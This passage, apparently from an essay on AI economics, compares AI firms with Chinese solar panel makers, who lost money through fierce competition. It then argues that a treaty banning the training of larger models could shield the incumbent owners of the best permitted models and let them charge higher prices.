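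Solar power also gives reason to doubt that owners always keep the gains. Chinese firms dominate panel manufacturing, but they have competed so fiercely that they have lost billions while their customers paid record low prices. The same could happen to AI companies if several sell similar models and anyone can download a decent substitute. Mousa's argument is strongest where one company has a system that nobody else can copy, which is what the developers of general AI hope to build.

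A ban would prevent anyone from earning that kind of profit from general AI. It might also protect the companies that already own the best permitted models. New solar factories kept opening and pushing prices down, but under the draft treaties a newcomer could not train a rival to the largest existing models without an exemption. The owners of those models could then charge more than they would in an open market, up to the point where customers switched to a free model.
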